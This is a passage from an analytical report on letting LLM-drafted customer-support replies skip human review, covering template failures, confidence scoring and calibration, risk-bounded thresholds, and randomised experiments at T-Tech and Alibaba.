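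These ratings mostly measure whether messages annoy people. Meta counts signals such as blocks, reports, mutes and archived chats toward the sender's overall score. A customer who is told to expect an oversized refund has little reason to do any of these. A company could copy the gradual release and automatic pauses for its own templates, but it would need a signal tied to accuracy, such as the number of replies staff later had to correct.

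### One refund reply, five failures

Suppose Maya, a customer of the invented company, orders a kettle for $40 and a set of mugs for $25, then sends the kettle back and asks when she will get her money. The approved template reads: "Hi *first name*, we have refunded *amount* for order *order number*. The money should arrive within five working days. You can return other items within 30 days of delivery." Filled in correctly, it contains her name, $40 and order number 4417.

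**An approved template can be sent in the wrong case.** The software recognises a question about a refund and picks this template, but the warehouse hasn't inspected the kettle and nobody has issued the refund, so the approved sentence Maya receives is false. Code can prevent this by blocking the template unless the payment system shows a completed refund for order 4417. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar rule at Nubank, whose agent confirms an outcome only on explicit success. But suppose Maya has returned items from two orders and the software answers about the older one. That refund went through, so the message matches the record and passes the check. Only her own words, or her answer to a follow-up question, can establish which order she meant.

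**A slot can contain the wrong value.** The message promises a refund of $65, the total for the order, instead of the $40 for the kettle. Code can compare the amount with the refund record and stop the message if they differ. Copying the amount directly from that record is safer still, because the language model never writes it. Either method works only if the programmer has chosen the right field. A check against the order total would approve $65 and stop the correct $40. Code can also reject a negative amount, a missing name or a date in the past. But if a warehouse employee typed $4 instead of $40 into the refund record, code comparing the message with the record would miss the mistake, because the two agree. Checking a second source, such as the price of the returned item, would expose it, though the company would have to allow for discounts and partial refunds.

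A message can have every word and number right for Maya and still go to someone else, who learns her name and what she is getting back. One cause on WhatsApp is a missing plus sign. If a business in India sends a message to the American number (631) 555-1234 without the plus sign and country code, the platform adds India's code, 91, and Meta warns that the message may reach the wrong person. Code can require the full international format and check that the number belongs to the account that placed order 4417, but it can't tell whether Maya has since given up that number or shares the phone with someone. She may not complain about the mistake, since she never sees the message.

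**A template can state an outdated policy.** In May the company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, and nobody changes the template. Each reply still has the correct refund amount, order number and recipient, but it gives the wrong return period. If all 300 daily refund replies use the template and nobody fixes it for ten days, 3,000 messages will contain the mistake. Meta automatically archives templates only after at least 12 months of inactivity, so it won't archive an outdated template that is used every day.

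The company can give each template an expiry date and an owner, and record which policy it depends on. Code can then block the template when the date passes or the policy's version number changes. Alternatively, every template can take the "30" from one policy record, so that a single correction reaches them all. A mistake in that record would also reach them all, and neither method helps if the manager who changes the policy doesn't update the record. On WhatsApp, Meta may need up to 24 hours to review a corrected template. Until Meta approves it, the company needs another way to answer, such as a free-form reply inside the window.

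A message can also become outdated on its way to the customer. WhatsApp keeps trying to deliver most messages for up to 30 days. If Maya's phone has been off for three weeks, she may read that her refund will arrive "within five working days" long after it has arrived. Companies can reduce this risk by setting a shorter delivery limit for utility templates. Stating the date of the refund in the message would also help.

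**A true message may not answer the question.** Suppose Maya also asks whether the company will repay the $6 she spent on return postage. The template correctly tells her about the $40 but leaves out the postage. The message passes all the earlier checks because they compare it with company records, not with her question. Code could send customer messages with several question marks to an employee, but people often ask for things without a question mark, and one question can contain two requests. Deciding whether a reply answers a request takes judgement. An LLM judge could attempt it, but Fox and colleagues found that such judges often miss omissions.

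The approvers can reduce this last risk by writing down what each template is for and which requests it must not answer. Maya's template might suit only customers who ask when a completed refund will arrive and ask nothing else. A narrower description lets the template cover fewer messages, and the company still relies on the classifier to detect Maya's second question. A line inviting Maya to reply if something is missing lets her correct the classifier's mistake, provided her reply goes to an employee and doesn't trigger the same template again.

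## Can a confidence score decide which messages go out unreviewed?

Templates help only with requests that someone anticipated. At the threshold stage, the software also sends newly written drafts without review if their confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, is above the cut-off. This works only if wrong drafts usually score lower than right ones, and the damage depends on the wrong drafts that still score above the cut-off.

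### Coverage and selective risk

A threshold's coverage is the share of messages that score above it and are sent unread. Its selective risk is the share of those messages that are wrong. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too.

The idea comes from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed systems that may decline to decide in doubtful cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces to this work the rule that the best system declines whenever the expected error is above a fixed limit. Applying the rule requires the true probability of an error, which a company with a pile of drafts does not know.

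The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) needs only a score that ranks answers from doubtful to safe. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate. An algorithm then tries different thresholds on labelled examples and looks for one that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted answers below that limit. In an image recognition test, a network misclassified about 6.5% of a set of small photographs. With the limit at 1%, the algorithm set aside about a fifth of the photographs, and the network misclassified 0.9% of the rest.

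### Where a score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Software can average these probabilities into a score for the whole reply. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the only confidence signal that exists without anyone having to ask for it or interpret the text. But the average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose Maya's refund reply has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99 except the amount, where $40 and $65 each have a probability of 0.5. The geometric average falls only from 0.99 to about 0.98. A rare first name could lower it just as much in a correct reply.

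The software can also prompt the model for a confidence level, such as "90% sure". This works with any model and costs almost nothing. Another method is to generate several answers to the same request and measure how often they agree. If nine drafts out of ten give the refund as $40, the score is 0.9. Ten drafts cost about ten times as much as one, and the software must compare the facts in them because the wording will differ.

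The last source is a checker, a separate program trained on past drafts that people labelled right or wrong. Some checkers read only the text. Others, known as probes, read the numbers inside the language model as it processes the reply, so they can't be used with most commercial models, whose makers don't expose those numbers. The labels can come from the stage when people review every draft. At T-Tech, a checker trained on employees' feedback had 3.84% higher precision than the model's raw confidence, according to Borovkov and colleagues.

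### Calibration is not enough

A score is calibrated if it matches how often drafts are right, so that about 90% of the drafts scored 0.9 are right. To be useful, it must also rank right drafts above wrong ones. If 98% of all drafts are right, a program that scores every draft 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the right drafts from the wrong ones.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) show how far these two qualities can diverge. They had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all asking for a fact from a supplied passage, and it got 81% right. For each kind of score, they looked for the threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers were right and measured how many answers would skip review. They repeated this on six collections of questions that the checkers had not been trained on. The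 calibration error in the table is the average gap between the score and the share of right answers, measured on the original questions.

| Score | Calibration error | Answers that skip review, original questions | Answers that skip review, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-only checker (the best of three on the original questions) | 0.30 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
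| Token probability | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two scores with the smallest calibration error were useless for deciding which answers could skip review. The LLM judge used only 13 different values for all 10,705 answers, and stated confidence used only eight, mostly close to the overall accuracy. The probe's scores were consistently too low, but a simple rescaling cut their calibration error to 0.006. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't fix a score that ranks them badly.

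Token probability was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the software averaged it over everything the model wrote instead of only the short answer. The chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one fell from 0.80 to 0.64, where random scores would give 0.5. Scores for customer replies full of greetings and apologies are likely to have the same problem.

These results come from one small model, and a larger one might judge its own work better. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on questions chosen to be hard for them. The models' stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 61% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.299. Rescaling cut that error to 0.034 but left the ranking at 61%. A separately trained text-reading checker ranked the answers correctly 86% of the time, with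 a calibration error of 0.107. For models the checker had never seen, about 100 labelled answers were enough to cut its calibration error from 0.21–0.30 to 0.05–0.08.

The signals rank differently on other tasks. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that stated confidence was the best-calibrated signal for grading students' answers. Even there, at most 19.5% of the grades could skip human review when errors were limited to 5%. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that prepares quotes. When its model picked from a fixed list of options, token probabilities were very well calibrated, with an error of 0.016, compared with 0.125 for stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe cut the calibration error of a forecasting model's stated confidence from 0.093 to 0.044, but ranked the forecasts no better.

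Agreement between repeated answers has had mixed results as a confidence score. Kotte tested six scores on eight datasets, and agreement was the best on seven, while most token-based scores did little better than chance. But in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), averaging the confidence stated with the majority answer gave a score that was off by 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Hayes and colleagues found that agreement was almost useless on their hard questions, however many samples they drew.

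Some of this disagreement comes from how confidence is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring token probabilities. The average ranking score rose from 0.568 to 0.757, and in eight of 20 settings the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that accurate models get flattering calibration figures. If two models always claim 100% confidence, and one is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.20, although they express confidence identically. A vendor's calibration figure is therefore weak evidence of how its confidence score will perform on another company's messages.

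The closest case to customer messages is a system at the bank Capital One that answers support agents' questions from an internal knowledge base. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on answers that experts had checked, and the system hides any answer that scores below a threshold. In their test, it hid 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the answers it displayed were right. The researchers rejected repeated sampling because it was too slow for live use.

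The evidence is therefore strongest for a trained checker, provided that the company tests it on its own messages. But the accuracy targets in these studies are low for customer support. A 5% error rate among displayed answers may be acceptable when a support agent reads them first. At the invented company, where 2% of all drafts are wrong, a 5% error rate among unreviewed messages would be worse than sending every draft unreviewed. At 97%, the strictest target Alves and Vermeersch tried, even their probe covered only 38.2% of the answers.

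### Setting a threshold on 1,000 drafts

Suppose the invented company takes 1,000 drafts that weren't used to build the score, and experts check each one against the customer's message and the records. They find that 20 are wrong. Of the 1,000 drafts, 600 score above 0.9, and six of those are wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, coverage is 60% and the observed selective risk is 1%.

The true risk could be higher, because another 600 drafts might contain four errors or ten. To account for this, Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact bound, which is the error rate at which 600 drafts would contain six or fewer errors only 5% of the time. That rate is about 2%, so the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of the messages above the threshold are wrong.

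That holds only if the company chose 0.9 before it looked at the results. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the most attractive one, it will tend to pick one that was lucky in this sample. Alves and Vermeersch saw how such luck can mislead when a threshold they had set to give one of their text-only checkers 97% accuracy gave 94.2% on answers not used to choose it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm corrects for this. For 1,000 drafts, it tries ten thresholds and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among them, which would raise the company's bound to about 2.6%. The company can avoid this correction by choosing the threshold on one set of drafts and measuring the risk on another.

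The bound also depends on every label being correct. If ordinary reviewers who catch a third of errors had labelled the sample, they would have recorded about two errors above the threshold instead of six. The observed risk would have been 0.33% and the upper bound about 1%, no higher than the error rate the experts found.

At 10,000 drafts a day, this threshold sends out 6,000 messages unread, 60 of them wrong. The other 4,000 drafts contain 140 errors, of which reviewers catch about 47 and miss 93. In total, 153 bad messages go out, 20 more than the 133 under full review. The company saves 100 hours of reading a day.

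It could spend some of those hours on the drafts that remain. If reviewers took two minutes over each of the 4,000 instead of one, Lijo's search model implies that they would catch 56% of the errors and miss 62. In total, 122 bad messages would go out each day and reviewers would spend 133 hours reading, both lower than under full review. The gain depends on the score concentrating errors in the review queue and on reviewers using the extra minute to search. Errors were strongly concentrated in Alves and Vermeersch's test, where 43% of the answers in the probe's queue were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

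A perfect score would hold back far fewer drafts. Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share that any method must hold back. If a share μ of all drafts is wrong and the company accepts a risk of α among those it sends unreviewed, that share is (μ − α)/(1 − α). For μ = 2% and α = 1%, this is about 1%, or 101 of the 10,000 drafts. The score in the example ranks drafts imperfectly, so it holds back 4,000 to reach the same risk.

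### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee that holds however good or bad the score is. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) requires a loss for each draft that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. For customer messages, the loss can be 1 if the draft is both sent and wrong, and 0 otherwise. The company sets a limit on the average loss. For each possible threshold, it counts the drafts in its labelled sample that would have been sent and wrong, adds one, and divides by the sample size plus one. It then uses the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the limit.

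In the example, six of 1,000 drafts would have been sent and wrong at a threshold of 0.9, so the calculation gives 7/1,001, or 0.7%. If the limit is 0.7%, 0.9 qualifies. On average, at most 0.7% of all drafts will then be sent and wrong, or 70 a day.

The 0.7% is a share of all drafts, including those that go to a reviewer. The basic method doesn't control the error rate among sent messages, because that rate can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. If a slightly higher threshold removed ten correct drafts and no wrong ones, the rate would rise from six in 600 to six in 590. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) lists newer methods that control the error rate among accepted answers. Of these, *LEC* (2025) limits the rate's expected value, and COIN uses an upper confidence bound much like the one above. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*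 (2026) extends the basic method to some losses that can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter.

The guarantee also averages over the labelled sample, not just the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many companies each drew a sample and set a threshold, their average risk would be within the limit, but some would exceed it by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of polyps with a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit. A company that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a high-probability bound such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

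**A low overall risk can hide a high risk for one class of message.** If 20 of the 600 drafts above the threshold are refund replies and two of those are wrong, the risk is 10% for refunds but still 1% overall. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found a similar pattern in how language models judge their own decisions. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But for particular groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, among loan applications, to 27 points too high, among comments being checked for toxicity.

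Angelopoulos and colleagues propose giving each risk its own limit, finding the threshold that each limit requires, and using the strictest. A company could also set a separate threshold for each message class. Both approaches need enough labelled drafts from every class. Two errors in 20 refund replies are compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%, so this sample can't justify any threshold for refunds.

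**The guarantee can fail when requests change.** It assumes that new drafts come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A product launch, a postal strike or a new version of the language model breaks that assumption. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 tests, and the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of them. These were severe tests, because the model made far more errors on the new data than the limit allowed. In a milder test, Kotte calibrated on earlier material and tested on later material, and a fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 settings. A threshold adjusted in response to observed errors exceeded it in one, but this method required checking whether each sent answer was right.

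### A confident draft can still need review

A threshold on confidence treats a wrong parcel date and a wrong promise of a large refund alike. To decide which drafts to review, the company must also weigh what an error would cost. Let c be the probability that the draft is right, L the loss from an error, s the catch rate and r the cost of a review. Sending the draft unread has an expected loss of (1 − c) × L. Reviewing it costs r and still leaves the errors that the reviewer misses, so the total is r + (1 − c) × L × (1 − s). Review is the cheaper choice when

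(1 − c) × L × s > r.

The left side is the expected loss that a reviewer prevents. With r = $1 and s = 1/3, the company gets the following limits.

| Loss from an error | Review pays if the error probability is above | The same limit if reviewers caught every error |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| $60 | 5% | 1.7% |
| $5 | 60% | 20% |
| $3 | Never | 33% |

Suppose a review costs $1 and catches a third of errors. A refund draft that is 99% likely to be right is still worth reviewing if an error would cost $600, because the review prevents an expected loss of $2. A delivery message that is only 50% likely to be right isn't worth reviewing if an error would cost $5, because the review prevents an expected loss of only 83 cents. A single confidence threshold of 0.9 would wrongly send the refund draft unreviewed and hold the delivery message for review.

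DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a similar rule, in which the software should act only when c is at least 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error). They assume that handing the case to a person removes the error, as in the last column. Real reviewers catch only one wrong draft in three, so the limits are three times as high. The rule then recommends less review, but the company might do better to improve the catch rate. The rule also considers only sending the draft or having it reviewed. If a draft is more likely wrong than right, an employee could discard it and write a new reply, or the software could ask the customer a question.

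L, the cost of an undetected error, is the hardest number to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred an error limit to a cost rule partly because meaningful costs are hard to specify in many applications. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, estimated L from the future business a company loses when customers leave. That estimate leaves out customers who lose money but never notice, or who notice and stay. If a company counts only its own losses, it will send some messages unreviewed that cost its customers more than a review would have cost the company.

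When errors are expensive, the rule also requires more precision than any of these scores can provide. If an error would cost $600, the company should review a draft with c = 0.994 and send one with c = 0.996 unreviewed. The checker from Hayes and colleagues had an average calibration error of 0.107, about 20 times the 0.5% chance of error at which the decision changes. It is safer to have a reviewer check every draft in such a class, whatever its score. Where an error costs a few dollars, almost any draft can go out unreviewed and the score hardly matters. The score is most useful for losses between these extremes, such as $60, where it has to separate drafts with a 2% chance of error from those with a 10% chance.

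A freeCodeCamp tutorial describes a support program that an engineer built for a 24-hour competition. The program always sends messages about stolen cards, fraud or data deletion to a person. It also requires a higher confidence score for risky tickets (0.7) than for ordinary questions (0.5). The engineer admits tuning every threshold on ten labelled tickets, so the specific values are not reliable.

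In the tutorial, ordinary code makes the decision, and it can apply the rule exactly every time once it has the four numbers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results support using code here. When they let eight language models decide whether to act or ask a person, the accuracy at which a model switched from asking to acting ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 90% for several others. Size and architecture didn't predict this threshold. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 64.7% of the time, and 87.1% when the researchers told it the costs and gave it more room to reason.

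### Confident answers from a stale help page

Every score discussed so far can be high for a wrong answer if the source is out of date. Suppose the invented company has updated its templates for the new 14-day return period, but the help page still lists 30 days. A customer asks how long she has, the program retrieves the page, and the model copies the number. The token probabilities and the model's stated confidence are both high because the number is in the retrieved text. Ten repeated drafts all give 30 days, and a checker that compares the draft with the page finds a perfect match.

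Most tests of confidence scores can't reveal this problem. Alves and Vermeersch used reading questions that treat the supplied passage as the truth, so a faithful copy of an outdated page would pass as a correct answer. Huang and colleagues assumed that the search had found the right material, and noted that legal and subject experts usually vet a bank's knowledge base. A company with less carefully maintained help pages can't make that assumption. A checker trained on past labels might make things worse. Having learned from hundreds of approved replies that "30 days" is right, it could give a low score to the first draft that correctly says 14.

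A draft doesn't show whether the help page it relies on is still current. The company can put expiry dates and policy-version checks on its help pages, as it does with its templates, and hold back any draft that relies on an expired page, even if its confidence score is high.

### Nobody labels the drafts that skip review

Once drafts scoring above 0.9 go out unread, reviewers check only the rest. The company can still see that about 3.5% of the drafts in the queue are wrong, but it can no longer see how many of the 6,000 messages it sends directly each day are wrong. If the error rate among those rose from 1% to 3%, 120 more bad messages would go out each day, and the review queue could look the same.

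The gap also affects the score. If the company retrains its checker only on reviewed drafts, the training data will contain no recent examples of mistakes that received high confidence scores, which are the ones the checker most needs to recognise.

Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people keep reviewing a fraction of the high-confidence answers, to detect changes and to obtain data for retraining. The selection has to be random, because if staff pick drafts that look odd, or only those just above the threshold, they will again miss the errors that look normal and score high.

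If the invented company pulled 2% of its confident drafts at random, reviewers would read 120 more a day. They would meet about eight errors a week at an error rate of 1%, and about 25 at 3%. Reviewers who catch only a third would find about three and eight, a much weaker signal. They therefore need more than the usual minute for each of these drafts, with the customer's message, the order record and the current policy all open. Reading the drafts before they go out would also spare some customers an error.

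The company must also weight the results, because each draft in the random sample represents 50 confident drafts, while each draft in the ordinary queue represents only itself. If the company pooled the two groups without weights, and its reviewers caught every error, it would find an error rate of about 3.4% when the true rate across all drafts is 2%. Retraining the checker on the unweighted pool would distort its scores in the same way.

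Even with the sample, the company learns of a change only after some bad messages have gone out. Kotte proves that a method with outcome data only for the answers it sends cannot guarantee a limit on errors under every possible change, unless it sends nothing. Reviewing drafts below the threshold supplies part of the missing information, and the random sample preserves some information about drafts above it. Reviewers should see both kinds of draft in one queue, without scores, because a high score such as 0.97 would encourage them to read less carefully.

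## What happened when firms stopped approving each message?

Two large firms have run controlled tests, in live customer support, of software that could handle whole conversations without a person approving each message. At the Russian firm T-Tech, software handled chats with bank customers as long as its confidence score was high enough. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an AI system answered simple requests on the shopping site Taobao while workers watched and could step in.

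### From recording to automatic execution at T-Tech

T-Tech's support employees chat with customers and click through guided procedures, such as account checks and credit requests, on the same screen. In an April 2026 paper, Borovkov and colleagues describe how the firm automated both kinds of work in three phases.

The firm first recorded what employees saw and did, usually for at least a week, and trained a small language model to predict their next step. In the second phase, the model proposed each step. Steps that changed nothing for the customer, such as opening a screen, could run automatically, but an employee had to accept or correct every critical action, such as sending a message or ending the chat. In the third phase, a checker trained on the employees' decisions scored each critical action. The software carried out actions that reached a threshold and passed the rest to an employee,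 resuming afterwards.

The third phase began with a trial period in which an employee still confirmed the final step of every session and fixed any earlier mistakes. Sessions could run entirely without an employee only after this trial. A new procedure was running automatically within about two weeks.

T-Tech set the threshold so that employees would also have accepted more than a target share, such as 90%, of the critical actions that the checker approved. High agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because employees may routinely accept drafts with an outdated refund deadline.

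Over one week of the approval phase, employees accepted 91.7% of proposed transfers to a colleague, 86.73% of clicks in the interface and 84.81% of proposals to close the chat, but only 50.81% of text messages. To estimate why employees rejected proposals, the researchers collected 9,370 rejections of all kinds over four days, sorted them into seven groups, had annotators read 100 from each and scaled up the results. In 37.2% of rejections, the proposal was acceptable but the employee preferred a different approach, such as using softer wording or making an optional check first. Another 43.2% were model errors, such as closing the chat too early or answering only one of several questions. In 6.9%, the software lacked something it needed, such as a photo the customer had sent. The remaining 12.7% fitted no clear category.

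If those shares also held for text messages alone, about 18 in 100 drafts would have been acceptable but rejected, and about 21 would have been wrong. This estimate is rough because the rejections also include clicks and closures. The researchers estimate that up to 26% of rejections may have occurred because the software cut off part of the conversation or the record of earlier steps before passing it to the model.

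Rejections based on taste also limit what a checker can learn, because no checker could predict perfectly whether a particular employee would want to add an emoji. On past cases, T-Tech's trained checker reached a precision of 74.68%, compared with 70.84% for the model's own confidence. Precision here is roughly the share of verdicts that matched the employees' decisions.

### Three tests at T-Tech

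T-Tech then ran three tests, assigning customers at random to one of two arrangements. The main measure was the time employees spent per customer, with fully automated sessions counting as zero.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Employee time per customer | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees alone, then automatic execution above a threshold | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 to 139.15 seconds | −39% |
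| Scripted chatbot backed by employees, then automatic execution | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 to 104.72 seconds | −16% |
| Automatic execution with final confirmation, then without it | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 to 150.13 seconds | −20% |

The third test comes closest to measuring how much time one approval step adds. Borovkov and colleagues report a saving of 25%, but the two means they print give 20%. The difference of 37.53 seconds is 25% of the lower mean, so they may have divided by that mean instead of the higher one. Their 95% confidence interval, from 23% to 28%, doesn't include 20% either. The percentages for the other two tests match their means. Whichever percentage is right, dropping the confirmation saved employees about 38 seconds per customer.

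In automatic mode, 45% of sessions ended without an employee stepping in. That figure includes chats in which the customer stopped replying, even if they wrote again later, because the later message started a new session. A customer who gave up in frustration counts as a success for automation. Employee time is a better measure because it is totaled for each customer and so includes work from a second contact during the test.

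Trained evaluators scored random samples of chats from 0 to 100 without knowing how each had been handled, and found no significant difference in quality in any of the three tests. The firm sampled 400 chats a day from each part of its traffic, enough to estimate a daily average to within about three points. If each group supplied 400 chats a day for a week, a difference of less than about 1.6 points would not have been significant. If one extra chat in 100 contained a mistake serious enough to lose all 100 points, the average would fall by only one point. The tests are therefore evidence against a broad decline in quality, but they could have missed a rise in serious mistakes. The scoring form has a separate entry for misinformation with critical consequences, but the published comparison includes only the total score.

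It is also unclear how many written messages went out unread. The researchers write in their ethics statement that sending messages requires explicit human approval. But in describing their method, they say the software carries out critical actions that the checker has approved, and they define sending a message as a critical action. Sessions could hardly have ended without an employee if a person had approved every message. The ethics statement may describe the earlier approval phase or only some messages. This matters because employees accepted proposed messages less often than any other kind of proposal. The researchers attribute the largest gains to frequent, low-risk procedural work, so their tests are better evidence for automating clicks than for sending newly written replies unread.

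### Returning one message class to approval

T-Tech divides its traffic into clusters by type of issue, much like message classes, and trains a separate model and checker for each. Employees still approve messages in small clusters, which have too few examples to train a reliable checker.

For the other clusters, the firm monitors the estimated precision of critical actions, how often employees reject a final step or repair earlier ones, how often customers come back, and customer satisfaction. If any of these crosses its limit, automatic execution stops for that cluster only. Employees go back to approving critical actions, and the firm retrains the model and checker on their latest decisions. The cluster then goes through the trial period with a new threshold before it returns to automatic execution.

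This keeps a fault in refund chats from halting automation for password resets. But once employees no longer confirm the final step, the firm depends more on returning customers and satisfaction scores. Borovkov and colleagues don't report how often the fallback was triggered or how many bad messages went out first.

Satisfaction can also fall even as automation increases. In an eight-day test with about 35,000 conversations, Stoianov and colleagues compared a newer AI agent with a scripted bot. The agent completed 80.8% of conversations without an employee, compared with 63.3% for the bot, and employee time per user was 30.4% lower. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent, at 4.38 compared with 4.45. The test had no group in which people reviewed the agent's drafts, so it did not measure the effect of human review.

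### Alibaba's randomised experiment

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a system that talked to customers directly, without anyone approving its messages. It identified the customer's problem, asked follow-up questions and applied Alibaba's standard procedures. Each chat had an assigned worker who could watch it and take over at any time. One algorithm checked for requests beyond the system's abilities and another for signs of frustration, and either could hand the chat to the worker.

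The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to work with the AI system and 345 to handle every chat themselves. The study covers 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment. Only 5.8% were standardised enough for the system. Alibaba labelled these eligible chats in both groups so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat. The estimates below compare how the two randomly assigned groups changed after the system arrived.

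| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | −16.8% | No significant change | −0.412 |
| All others, handled by people | −1.8% | No significant change | +0.091 |
| All chats together | −3.2% | No significant change | No significant change |

Repeat contacts may have risen for AI-eligible chats. Analysing the data by day gave an estimated rise of 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval: about one point lower to five points higher). Analysing it by hour gave a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. Across the whole study, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue, so this measure also includes many problems unrelated to the AI system.

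The fall in ratings is much clearer, although customers rated only 17% of chats. Such a fall isn't inevitable. Gupta and colleagues report that, in most uses, satisfaction with Nubank's AI was within a few percentage points of satisfaction with expert staff.

Chats that did not involve the AI system improved slightly. Workers who had the system switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other conversations. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system freed up attention for harder cases. Pay may also have encouraged workers to spend any spare attention on these chats, because they earned a quality bonus on them, while their pay for AI-eligible chats depended on volume, apparently without the bonus.

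People handled about 94% of the chats, so the small gain on those chats offset the large loss on AI-eligible chats. If both effects stayed the same as the AI system took on more work, the average rating would begin to fall once the system handled more than about 18% of chats. But the effects would probably change, because the added chats would be less standardised.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Alibaba experiment, run in January and February 2024, in which workers could check AI drafts before sending them. About half of the 5,940 workers, all with less than a year's experience, received suggestions that they could send with one click, edit or ignore, and they used them in roughly a fifth of their chats. Access to the suggestions raised ratings by 0.042 points and left repeat contacts unchanged. But among the fifth of workers with the best previous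 ratings, ratings fell by 0.283 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

The small gain in the experiment with human review and the large loss in the one without it can't be compared directly, because Alibaba never randomly assigned workers to one arrangement or the other. The experiments also used different AI systems and covered different kinds of chat, and the later one compared the AI system with people working alone. Neither experiment measures what customers lose when a worker stops approving the same drafts.

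### Four ways a chat could end

To find out where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues divided the AI system's chats by whether a person took over and why. They matched 11,069 of these chats one to one with chats that workers in the other group had handled alone. The pairs were similar in issue type, customer history, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

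The researchers measured duration on a logarithmic scale and reported the differences as percentages, which is nearly exact for small changes but not for large ones. The table shows converted figures, so the reported fall of 64.6% in the last row appears as 48%. The same conversion changes the randomised fall of 16.8% to about 15.5%.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
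|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a request the AI couldn't handle | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over on their own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.858 |

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised ones. A matched human chat started in much the same way, but nobody knows whether its customer would also have become angry. The second row compares AI chats that had already gone badly with human chats that may have gone well or badly, which probably makes the AI system look worse than it was. The last row has the opposite bias because it contains only chats that went smoothly enough to need no help, which makes their low ratings more striking.

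The four changes in rating, weighted by their share of chats, average about −0.45 points, close to the randomised estimate of −0.412. Roughly two thirds of that fall comes from chats that nobody took over. Taking over angry customers' chats sooner would have helped those customers but recovered only a small part of the overall loss.

Customers served by the system alone did not come back more often than those served by people, so Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the system communicated. But some of the customers served by the system may have given up or accepted a wrong answer.

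### Why late takeovers failed

When the AI system got a request it couldn't handle, the algorithm usually handed over the chat early. A worker could then finish it as well as if the AI had never been involved, though it took longer. The algorithm handed over frustrated customers much later, after several fruitless exchanges. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative also acted early, when customers were only moderately annoyed.

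Workers put less effort into the late takeovers. They sent about ten messages on average after a technical handover and about nine after an emotional one, with slightly longer delays. Their replies, graded by a language model, showed less effort to seek information or offer solutions, but about the same empathy. The researchers liken this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have learned that effort makes no difference.

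That explanation is plausible, but the differences in effort are small compared with the 0.928-point fall in ratings. The customer's anger may account for most of the fall, whatever the worker did afterwards. Pay may also have reduced effort, because a difficult rescue takes time and workers apparently got no bonus for quality. But pay can't fully explain the pattern, since workers on the same terms tried harder after technical handovers.

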